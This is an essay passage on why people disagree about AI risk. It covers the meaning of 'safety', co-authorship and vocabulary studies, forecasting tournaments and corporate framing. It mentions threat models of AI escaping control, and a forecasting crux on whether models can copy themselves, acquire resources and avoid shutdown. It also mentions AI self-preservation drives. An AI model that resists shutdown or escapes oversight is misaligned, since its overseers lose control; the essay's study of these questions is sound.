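The engineer and the adviser might agree on all the facts and still have a good reason to argue about "safe". If the law lets the department use only safe systems, whether it can use this one depends on what the word means. Chalmers accepts that some words matter in this way. A philosopher can distinguish several senses of "torture", but whether people apply the word to a particular act makes a grave difference in politics.

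Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call this kind of argument metalinguistic negotiation. They developed the idea in reply to a story by the philosopher R. M. Hare (they call its stereotypes pernicious) about a missionary among islanders who collect scalps. The missionary and the islanders all use "good" as praise, but for very different people. Hare reasoned that because the two sides plainly disagree, they must mean the same thing by "good". Plunkett and Sundell reject this, arguing that people can mean different things by a word and still disagree, because each is pressing the other to use it in a certain way.

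Two sports fans who argue over whether a racehorse is an athlete, for example, both know how fast it ran. They disagree about whether a horse should get the kind of honour that goes with the word. Because they use the word "athlete" without discussing the word itself, even they can easily miss that they are negotiating how it should be used. Plunkett and Sundell think this happens all the time, though they don't claim that any particular debate has to work this way.

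Yudkowsky says that fair bank loans and human survival need different names, and Nelson replies that the broad meaning came first. They are arguing about who gets to use a valuable label. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini openly argue about this label in *What Is AI Safety?*. They say they have no interest in terminology for its own sake, but the boundaries of a field affect what its researchers read, whom they work with and whom politicians treat as experts. Governments have cared enough about the word to rename institutes and summits.

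Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI. They think most researchers would accept this definition if asked, but that many act on a narrower one. Some treat the field as being about future catastrophes, and others as a branch of safety engineering. The Wikipedia entry draws on both views, defining the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harms and adding that existential risk is a particular concern.

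They judge the definitions by how well each explains what unites the work that people already regard as AI safety. The definition based on catastrophe does this poorly, because most of this work consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection with catastrophe. For example, a language model produces hate speech for the same reason that it produces instructions for making bombs, which is that the text it learned from contained both. The engineering definition excludes arguments about whether intelligent machines would tend to seek power, which have been central to the field but don't use engineering methods.

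A definition should also help reduce harm, so Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. The first ranks projects by how much harm they would prevent. The second considers only projects to prevent future catastrophes, and the third only projects that use engineering methods. They expect the first to prevent the most harm, because it has no reason to pass over a good project. If work on catastrophes is the most useful, the first community will fund it anyway. They conclude that AI companies should not have separate ethics and safety teams, and that funders should stop expecting applicants to talk about catastrophe.

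This argument assumes too much in favor of the broad definition. It compares a community that ranks projects correctly with two that follow a restrictive rule, but changing a definition doesn't enable anyone to rank projects correctly. A real funder would have to weigh a disputed chance of extinction against discrimination that is happening now, which is what the two sides disagree about. Under a single label, they would have the same dispute over the budget instead of the definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves suspect that work on catastrophes will turn out not to deserve priority. Someone who fears extinction could reasonably reply that this suspicion is why such work needs its own name and budget.

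The definition also depends on aims, which are easy to claim. A company that builds a more powerful model to keep a less careful rival from building it first can say that it aims to reduce harm from AI, but few people would call the whole project safety research.

The broad definition is still too narrow for the philosophical reading, and Appraise's philosophical conversation would remain largely outside AI safety even if everyone adopted it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list what the definition excludes to show that it isn't trivial. They exclude much of the work on power and legitimacy, because those questions don't fit naturally into the language of reducing harm. They also exclude work whose main aim is justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and work on how AI could help people flourish. In their view, safety research usually takes for granted that a certain outcome is harmful and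 measurable.

*Views on AI aren't binary* suggests a distinction that may describe the disagreement better. The philosopher John Rawls separated the concept of justice, which nearly everyone shares, from people's different conceptions of what justice requires. Both sides plausibly share a concept of AI safety, roughly that AI should not do serious harm, but have rival conceptions of what it requires. If so, they mean much the same thing by the term.

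### A line that moves with the speaker

"Technical" and "philosophical" also cause confusion because people draw the line between them in different places. The public affairs professionals behind Appraise separate rules from values, so they count regulation as technical. Machine learning researchers tend to separate experiments from arguments, especially arguments about superintelligence. Amodei and Olah drew roughly this line in 2016 when they wanted to replace speculation with work on real systems. Scholars of AI ethics often separate control from justice, as Roytburg and Miller (2025) do in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Safety researchers ask how to keep a system to its objective, while ethics researchers ask whose interests the objective represents.

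The same piece of work can change sides depending on who is sorting it:

| Piece of work | Rules or values? | Experiments or arguments? | Control or justice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proposal to license the most powerful models | Technical | Philosophical | Technical |
| An argument that a superintelligent machine would seek power | Neither | Philosophical | Technical |
| A statistical audit of a hiring system for sex discrimination | Technical | Technical | Philosophical |

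An official who calls a meeting to discuss "only the technical issues" may thus expect draft rules, while the machine learning researchers bring test results. An ethics scholar may stay at home, assuming the meeting will not cover discrimination. Each has understood the invitation correctly by their own definition of "technical". This is the clearest case of the two sides meaning different things by the same words, and the official could easily fix it by writing "whether to license models, and which tests to require" instead.

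### Who works with whom

If the two sides meant different things by the same words, one might expect them to work separately. Roytburg and Miller looked for such a split in 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 terms from safety research and 102 from ethics research, then had a language model discard papers on other subjects. Of the 6,442 papers left, 44.6% matched only safety terms, 45.9% only ethics terms, and 9.5% both. They classified the authors in the same way and mapped who had written papers together.

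They report that 83.1% of collaborations took place within one community or the other, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. They conclude that the divide is structural and that work across it depends on a few people.

Both figures need some care. The 83.1% is a share of the links between co-authors, and it seems to leave out many authors. The map covers the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and 51% of them had used terms from both lists. Roytburg and Miller also give separate figures of 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. These combine to give exactly 83.1% if the calculation ignores every link involving an author who used both sets of terms. (The total can be higher than both figures because a link between the two communities counts against each of them, but only once in the total.) If so, the finding is that authors who use only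 one vocabulary mostly work with others who use only that vocabulary, which is much less surprising.

The abstract applies the 5% figure to papers, but the detailed results are about authors. The shortest chain of co-authors between a safety author and an ethics author usually runs through someone with many collaborators. The best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of these chains. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so a few well-connected authors would produce nearly the same result in a field with no divide.

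They have better evidence in the distance between authors. Five or fewer steps along the chain connected 16.9% of the pairs with one author from each community, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. This suggests a gap between the communities, but hardly a complete separation, because the same number of steps connected only 15.0% of the pairs in which both authors worked on ethics.

Sorting papers by keyword also cannot show whether people mean different things by the same words, because it detects only differences in wording. If both communities wrote about "AI safety" and meant different things by it, the search would record the same match for each. A paper on how a model reaches its decisions counts towards safety if it uses the term "interpretability" and towards ethics if it uses "fairness metrics" or "algorithmic audit", even if the researchers are studying the same model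 for similar reasons. Roytburg and Miller themselves point out that the two communities share concerns under different names, such as "accountability" in ethics and "scalable oversight" in safety.

Co-authorship shows who works together, but not whether people read or understand each other's papers. Citations might have given some indication, but Roytburg and Miller deliberately left them out. They also didn't compare safety and ethics with another pair of neighbouring fields, and since specialists usually write with others in their own field, we can't tell from this study whether 83.1% is unusual.

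### How "safety" changed at OpenAI

The meaning of a word can also drift within a single organisation. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, studied 424 articles published on OpenAI's website between December 2015 and July 2025, along with the company's research publications. In the web articles from 2024, "safe" and related words appeared 687 times, and "ethics" and its variants appeared seven times. Only 16 of the 424 articles used any form of "ethics". The article that used it most announced a new compliance chief whose previous job title included the word.

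These are raw counts, so they partly reflect how much OpenAI was publishing. The phrases around the word are more informative. In the early years they included "concrete safety problem", and in 2019 "safety gym environment", which refers to software for testing learning systems. From 2020 to 2022 the articles began to mention a "safety bounty" and a "safety incident", and later a committee for safety and security. By 2025 typical phrases were "safety check" and "safety testing". The word had gone from describing a set of research problems to describing procedures that a company carries out, and it had also come to cover much of the website's discussion of governance, security and transparency.

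Wilfley and colleagues see this as evidence of ethics-washing, the use of ethical language for reputation without accepting real constraints. Word counts can't establish that, because an article can deal with discrimination at length without using the word "ethics", and a company that wanted to look ethical would presumably use the word more often. The study does show that OpenAI's vocabulary varied with its readers. Some form of "ethics" appeared in 17.2% of its research publications, compared with 3.8% of its web articles, and two of the three publications that used it most had co-authors from outside the company.

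The same study shows how keyword counts can mislead. The web articles used "policy" 143 times in 2017 and 122 times in 2024, but in 2017 the word mostly had its machine learning meaning, where a policy is the rule by which a system chooses its next action. The governance sense became common later, so the similar counts would badly mislead anyone using them to track OpenAI's interest in regulation.

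### More than two sides

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Jacy Reese Anthis, Erik Brynjolfsson and James Evans took a more open approach than studies that sort people into two groups and so are bound to find two. They analysed 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million Twitter posts, and used the topics they found to guide 57 interviews with 44 people who worked with AI. They held the interviews in 2021 and 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT, and spoke to 13 people both times.

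They identified three main debates. The debate over method is about whether to build AI from rules written by experts or let its abilities emerge from data and computing power. The debate over mind is about whether an AI system is a tool or something closer to a coworker. The debate over morality is mostly about whether to slow AI down or speed it up. None of these debates matches the division between technical and philosophical, wherever one draws it, and a position in one doesn't determine a position in another. One interviewee, Raymond, wanted AI to have a mind of its own for safety, because a mere tool could never refuse an evil person's order.

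Another interviewee, Paul, said, "There's no such thing as bias in an AI." He accepted that a system with bad data gives biased results, which is all that many people mean when they call an AI biased, but he denied that the AI itself could be to blame. If they followed Chalmers's method and dropped the word "bias", Paul and his opponents might agree about the results and still have to decide who should answer for them. Paul had seen that question stop a discussion on the AI ethics committee of a large international organisation. The committee broke up without agreeing on any standard. By his account, the other members were frustrated that they could not make the AI a moral agent, whereas he thought the committee could have agreed on some basic things.

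That account comes from one man's memory of one committee. Anthis and colleagues found their interviewees through LinkedIn events and conducted all the interviews in English. Half of the interviewees lived in the United States. The study can show that these debates exist among people who work with AI, but not how common each position is elsewhere.

*Views on AI aren't binary* goes further and blames some of the conflict on the names of the camps. Calling one side "ethics" suggests that concern for future generations is not an ethical view, and reserving "safety" for extinction suggests that a biased police system does not threaten the safety of the people it misidentifies. Even "short-term" can sound like an accusation of short-sightedness, although discrimination will probably last a long time. People also disagree about whether AI companies have too much power for a democracy, whether anyone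 can measure intelligence, and whether it is dangerous to publish powerful models openly. Their answers may correlate with the two camps, but many people hold combinations of views that fit neither.

The objection is fair, and it counts against explaining the whole dispute by two meanings of one word. But the fact that there are many positions doesn't mean that people disagree only about words. Bristow and colleagues think that one of the deepest disagreements is about how likely AI is to escape human control. One group expects that, if the technology keeps developing, people will eventually be able to build autonomous systems that nobody can control. The other thinks this is extremely unlikely for the foreseeable future, if it is possible at all. Both groups can state these views without using the words "safe", "aligned" or "existential", and they will still disagree.

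## Whether they expect different futures

Two people who want the same future may still oppose each other on every bill if one thinks AI will probably escape human control and the other thinks it almost certainly won't. This should be the easiest kind of disagreement to settle, because they can share what they know, name the events that would prove one of them wrong, and wait. Forecasters have tried the first two steps fairly carefully, and their forecasts hardly changed.

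### Two accounts of the coming decades

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, is the best-known story of rapid change. In it, companies use AI to speed up AI research, and each generation of systems helps to build a better one. Within a few years, this process, called recursive self-improvement, gives the companies a superintelligence, which kills everyone in one of the two endings.

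Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as normal technology is the best-known alternative. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reduces this view to the causal claim that a long chain of steps lies between a more capable model and any effect on society. Developers have to turn the model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change. Each step limits how quickly the effects can arrive. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks. Since AI does good or harm only when somebody deploys it, Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about how fast models improve than about how people use them. They also think people can keep AI under control without first solving the alignment problem.

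Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so they found it strange that some readers warmed to their theory in 2025 because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them. By the same reasoning, they said, a breakthrough should not count against the theory. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. Someone who accepts *AI 2027* would see this as the start of the scenario it describes. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the obstacles lie outside the technology, so better AI can't remove them.

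They have made some predictions that could fail, although a theory that survives both disappointments and breakthroughs may look impossible to refute. They expect AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely rather than slightly wrong.

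Many people have looked for a position between the two theories. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is surprisingly hard, because each theory is consistent and a mixture may contradict itself. If a mediator proposed that superintelligence will arrive in 2045 instead of 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept this as a compromise, because they object to something other than the date. Alexander might accept the later date and still expect the same catastrophe.

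The two sides even disagree about which questions are cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the larger issue. For Alexander, recursive self-improvement is a crux, and he was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor barely mentioned it. The *AI 2027* team asks Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, and considers their lack of a detailed answer a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor think such scenarios make sense only to someone who already shares the team's worldview, because political choices could lead to very different futures. When they wrote that trained people are already close to the limit of what anyone can forecast, Alexander replied that evolution on the African savannah never selected for forecasting. But they had meant people equipped with tools, including AI, and had explicitly rejected a biological idea of human ability.

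*conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this problem as a difference in "primitives", the basic concepts from which people build their picture of the world. Asking two people how an event would change their forecasts is less useful if only one of them thinks in terms of such events. Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor have had good results from moderated conversations, and authors from both sides later wrote a joint essay on what they agree about.

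### Eight weeks of organised argument

People who disagree should find it easier to compare their views if they state probabilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not fully understood the arguments.

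The Institute responded with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find where and why they differ. The project ran in April and May 2023, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (a journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025). They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction below 1%. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, whom they expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. This second group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

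The participants argued for eight weeks on an online forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with an opponent, and the pair had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

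They were forecasting existential catastrophe, which the organisers defined as either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
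| AI kills more than 60% of humanity by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant work that requires thinking, by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the small movement towards agreement had little to do with the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said the reason was the political response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to take notice.

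Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible explanations for the gap: the groups did not understand each other, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or their worldviews differed on much more than AI.

Misunderstanding seems unlikely to explain the disagreement. In a survey at the end, the two groups gave very similar lists of the best arguments on each side. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought many things would have to go wrong at once, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger rested mostly on theory. The sceptics could explain why alignment might be difficult and why competition might make companies careless. However, Rosenberg and colleagues judged the similarity themselves, and people can repeat an argument without appreciating its strength. Three of the 11 concerned participants were also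 dissatisfied with their opponents. But the sceptics had spent 80 hours on the subject and could state the other side's case, so unfamiliarity with that case probably doesn't explain their scepticism.

### What would change their minds by 2030

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. For the most promising ones, each participant estimated how likely the event was to happen by 2030 and, if it did, how likely a catastrophe would be.

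The best crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance and would become slightly less worried if it didn't happen. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't settle the question by itself, because an evaluator has to find all three abilities.

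According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant, but a question can matter a great deal to both sides without bringing them closer on average. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a typical participant's best question for each group. Suppose both questions are about the same event, and both participants give it a 20% chance. The concerned participant's forecast of catastrophe would fall from 25% to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The sceptic's forecast would rise from 1% to 3.37% if the event happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't.

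If the event happens, the gap shrinks from 24 points to 2.83. If it doesn't, the gap grows to 29.29. The average, weighted by the chance of each result, is

$$0.2 \times 2.83 + 0.8 \times 29.29 \approx 24.$$

The expected gap has not changed because a consistent forecaster's possible future forecasts must average out to the present one. If they didn't, the forecaster should change the present forecast now. So if two people agree on how likely an event is, the possible future differences between their forecasts must average out to the present difference. They can expect to converge, in percentage points, only if they disagree about how likely the event is.

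The METR question meets this condition. The pair that produced the 5% figure were a sceptic and a concerned participant who appear under the names Blake and Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

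To get a single probability for the finding, Rosenberg and colleagues take the geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds, which is the square root of one person's odds multiplied by the other's:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15}{0.85} \times \frac{0.315}{0.685}} \approx 0.285.$$

Odds of 0.285 correspond to a probability of about 22%. With that probability, the gap should shrink by 1.0 point, or 4.6%, to about 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues report a gap of 21.48 points and a fall of 5.35%, apparently because they measured the percentage on the logarithmic scale they use to rank questions and then applied it to the gap in points.

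The choice of probability matters more than this small discrepancy. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points using Yael's probability of 31.5%, but falls to about 20.9 using Blake's 15%. Blake thinks the evaluators will probably find nothing and that Yael will then become less worried, whereas Yael expects no convergence on average. The headline figure is a compromise between the two.

The sceptics' very low forecasts also limit how much they can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently believe they have more than a one-in-ten chance of later putting it above 1%. And a single question about 2030 may come too early to provide much evidence about 2100.

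### Different evidence for different people

The groups also disagreed about which events would be informative. For instance, both gave a 5% chance that by 2030 most people who had thought carefully about the alignment problem would agree on a solution in principle. If that happened, the median forecast among the concerned would fall from 25% to 2%, but the median among the sceptics would stay at 0.1%. The sceptics also thought it more likely than the concerned did that AI would solve new mathematical problems. AI has since solved several famous ones, but in 2023 both groups estimated that such news would barely change their forecasts.

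Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction at 5% or more, and the concerned group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a change of mind among people whose reasoning you trust suggests that there is surprising new information. If each side mostly trusts its own experts, new evidence may not persuade the rest of that side until it has persuaded those experts.

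A separate study by the same institute, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), found a similar pattern. The researchers interviewed 24 people, mostly AI and existential risk experts, and turned their ideas into 75 forecasting questions. The superforecasters who rated the questions learned most from those about concrete harm, such as AI causing large numbers of deaths without an effective response. The experts were more interested in advanced capabilities and in whether anyone had aligned AI successfully. Only eight superforecasters rated the questions, and the researchers call the evidence for this difference weak. But the difference fits the adversarial collaboration, where the sceptics were waiting for harm they could see, while the concerned already gave weight to theoretical reasons for expecting it.

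The participants agreed on what question they were discussing but only partly on which considerations were relevant to it. How a person corrects a forecast depends on what they count as evidence, even though a forecast looks like a factual belief that evidence can correct.

### The thousand-year forecast

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both expected AI to outperform people at nearly all intellectual work by 2100. They were also fairly close on whether AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the population, or a severe fall in human well-being within 1,000 years. The concerned participants put most of this danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period.

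Asking about extinction or near-extinction in this century therefore explains only part of the original gap, since the groups remained far apart on whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity by 2100. But "sceptic" is a misleading name for someone who sees a 30% chance of disaster eventually. Several sceptics called the risk worryingly high. One argued that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should prompt the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

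Rosenberg and colleagues found different starting points behind the difference in timing. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned started from the example of humans, a more intelligent species whose arrival on most continents led to the extinction of many large mammals. They were also more willing to trust arguments with many theoretical steps, which the sceptics doubted were useful for predicting the future. These attitudes might well divide the same people on subjects other than AI.

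People in adversarial collaborations often keep their original theory. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) heard from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics, for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% called it complicated. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". All of them had completed or nearly completed their projects, so their answers may make such collaborations look more successful than they usually are. They also had an advantage over the AI forecasters, because they could design an experiment and see the result.

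### When honest people should agree

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem that makes lasting disagreement look irrational. It applies to people who reason by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new information. The starting probability is called a prior, and the updated one a posterior. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* states the theorem, if such people have identical priors, and their posteriors and rationality are common knowledge, then their posteriors must be identical. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

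Suppose two engineers both think there is a 50% chance that a machine is faulty. Each privately runs a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. One test finds a fault, so that engineer now puts the chance at 80%. The other finds nothing, so that engineer puts it at 20%. If they tell each other only these numbers, each can work out what the other's test showed. The two results cancel out, so both engineers return to 50%.

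The forecasters also knew each other's numbers and many of the reasons behind them, but they still disagreed. Nobody reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule, least of all in the ten minutes that participants had for most questions. It's also hard to establish that everyone is reporting an honest estimate. But the condition that fails most clearly is identical priors. Someone who starts from the usual pace of change has a different prior from someone who starts from the fate of the mammoth, so neither can infer from the other's number that the other has seen something new.

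When priors differ, even evidence that both sides interpret in the same way can push their forecasts further apart. Bayes' rule is simplest when probabilities are written as odds:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{strength of the evidence}.$$

A 25% chance of catastrophe means odds of 1 to 3, and a 0.1% chance means odds of 1 to 999. Suppose a discovery is made that both people think would be ten times as likely if a catastrophe were coming. The concerned person's odds become 10 to 3, or 77%, and the sceptic's become 10 to 999, or about 1%. Both have responded correctly, yet the gap between them has grown from 25 points to 76. If such discoveries kept coming, the two would eventually agree, but that might be too late to be useful.

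The philosopher Robert Fogelin offered a more pessimistic explanation in his 1985 article *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*. He argued that ordinary arguments work because people share many background beliefs and ways of settling questions. A disagreement is deep when it comes from a clash between background principles. The parties may be unbiased, consistent and rigorous and still lack the common ground they would need to change each other's minds by argument. One of his examples was abortion, which Schön and Rein also used as an example of a policy controversy.

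The forecasters' disagreement was only partly deep in this sense. They shared a definition of catastrophe, the mathematics of probability and a belief that some test results would be informative, but they didn't agree on a starting point or on how much weight to give a theoretical argument. The dispute between *AI 2027* and AI as normal technology is closer to Fogelin's description, because each side thinks the other is asking the wrong questions. But it's hard to tell whether argument can't resolve a disagreement or just hasn't resolved it yet, and Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about elections and persuasion at least give both sides something to check.

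### Whether the sceptics have read the literature

Many AI experts may be unworried because they don't know the research on AI safety. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a large machine learning conference, and received 111 responses (about 10%). "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

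Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The clusters are loose, though. In Field's table, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

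Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and staying switched on. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term, but this doesn't fit the detailed results, in which 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it.) Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we could always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

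That is possible, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The cause could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about the dangers. Safety researchers also know these terms because of their jobs. Field's percentages imply that only eight respondents were safety researchers, though their reported average answers fit a group of seven. Most of these researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

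Field also tested whether reading would change people's minds, by giving each respondent one of four short texts at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. The results showed a slight trend towards concern, but no clear effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of whether better information would help. The adversarial collaboration was a much stronger test, and the sceptics in it still put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12%.

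### Forecasts, causes and values

The podcast guests studied by Koçak and colleagues had never agreed to debate each other, but on existential risk they too differed mostly over causes and forecasts. Koçak and colleagues also compared the premises of the guests' arguments with the roots of their disagreements. Claims about present facts made up 38.6% of the premises but only about half that share of the roots. Forecasts made up 10.7% of the premises and more than twice that share of the roots. In the debate about jobs, forecasts accounted for nearly half of the roots. Values seemed to matter more in the debate about AI companions, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

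The causal arguments about extinction mostly concern whether people can design AI to behave as they want, or whether its behaviour will emerge in ways nobody foresees. Pessimists argue that a superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans, or that technology is outpacing oversight. Optimists reply that nobody has a credible way to build a superintelligence soon, or that AI lacks the drives evolution gave animals. On jobs, people disagree about whether history is a good guide. When earlier machines replaced routine work, people found other work, but some pessimists doubt this will happen again when machines can also think.

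Koçak and colleagues cite the adversarial collaboration as independent evidence that these disputes are not mainly moral. This claims too much, because none of the four explanations that Rosenberg and colleagues considered was about moral values. They also chose participants for their very different forecasts of catastrophe, so it would be surprising if those participants disagreed mainly about ethics. Neither group had an obvious place for someone whose main fear is that a few companies will own the most powerful machines.

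Different expectations therefore explain much of the argument about extinction, which takes place largely within the technical reading, but less of the difference between the technical and philosophical readings. A person could accept either the sceptics' 0.12% or the concerned participants' 20% and still ask who has the right to impose that risk on everyone else, a question that forecasts can't settle.

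### How early forecasts have fared

Some early predictions can now be checked. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts were closer, which counts somewhat in their favour, but people who are good at predicting technology may be worse at predicting its effects on society. Narayanan and Kapoor judged Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the years to 2026 to be eerily accurate about the technology but generally wrong about its social effects.

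## Whether frames are a cover for interests

Nvidia would lose customers under export controls on chips and opposes them, while Anthropic would face weaker Chinese rivals and supports them. Perhaps people adopt whichever frame serves their interests. If so, helping them understand each other will not end the argument. A company that calls AI a race because races favour the fastest company may understand its critics perfectly and still keep calling it a race.

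A frame can be worth a lot of money. If the problem is that a superintelligence may escape control, governments have to consult people at the companies building it, because many of those who know most about it work there, whereas if the problem is that a few companies own too much, governments investigate those same people. A profitable frame can spread even if everyone who holds it is sincere, because companies hire people who share their outlook, investors fund outlooks that make money, and campaigners whose warnings attract no donations eventually have to leave for other jobs.

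### The words companies and campaigners choose

Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, sorted the metaphors in about 300,000 words on AI from Britain, the European Union and the United States. Much of the material came from legislative committees, where companies, officials, academics and campaigners address the same politicians. Speakers from industry repeatedly described AI as a race. The metaphor implies that everyone wants the prize, the runners have already started, and the public should cheer for its champion. Rules can stop the runners from cheating, but they don't address whether to hold the race. One of Stone's examples is Amodei, who asked US senators for testing at regular "checkpoints" as companies raced to be first.

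Campaigners and academics mixed many metaphors and often talked about war, but Stone found that they agreed on neither the enemy nor what victory would mean. Some blamed Mark Zuckerberg or Sam Altman, and others blamed AI itself. Stone thinks that listeners who accept the talk of war but find these villains unconvincing settle on a foreign power such as China, and then want their own country's companies to win the race. The campaigners would then have increased support for the companies they hoped to restrain.

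Stone infers from industry's consistency that it chooses its words deliberately. But the civil servants in the sample also consistently described policy as a journey, and Stone says this didn't help them, because legislators could hardly tell them apart from the companies. Consistency can also arise without planning, since colleagues pick up each other's phrases. Stone doesn't count how often each group used each metaphor, and didn't test whether talk of war leads listeners to blame China. A metaphor also doesn't commit anyone to a policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still describes AI as a journey, but now says that companies must slow down for its "most treacherous stretch".

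*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) examines how company leaders claim authority over the future. It compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about ten times as long and much more hedged. Both men express caution before predicting marvels. Amodei criticises AI leaders who sound like prophets, then foresees cures for most diseases and a doubled human lifespan. Both present AI as the next step in history, not as the result of decisions by executives and investors. They acknowledge risks but don't change their forecasts to account for them. Both make their companies seem essential to a good future without mentioning competitors, revenue or shareholders.

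The two men are rivals and had good reasons to sound different, so Barkett attributes the resemblance largely to their shared position as heads of private companies who speak for humanity but don't answer to voters. Barkett does not accuse either of bad faith. On this account, "cover" is slightly the wrong word, because it implies the interest existed before the frame. An executive who writes as a guardian of humanity's future helps create that role, and then has an interest in keeping it.

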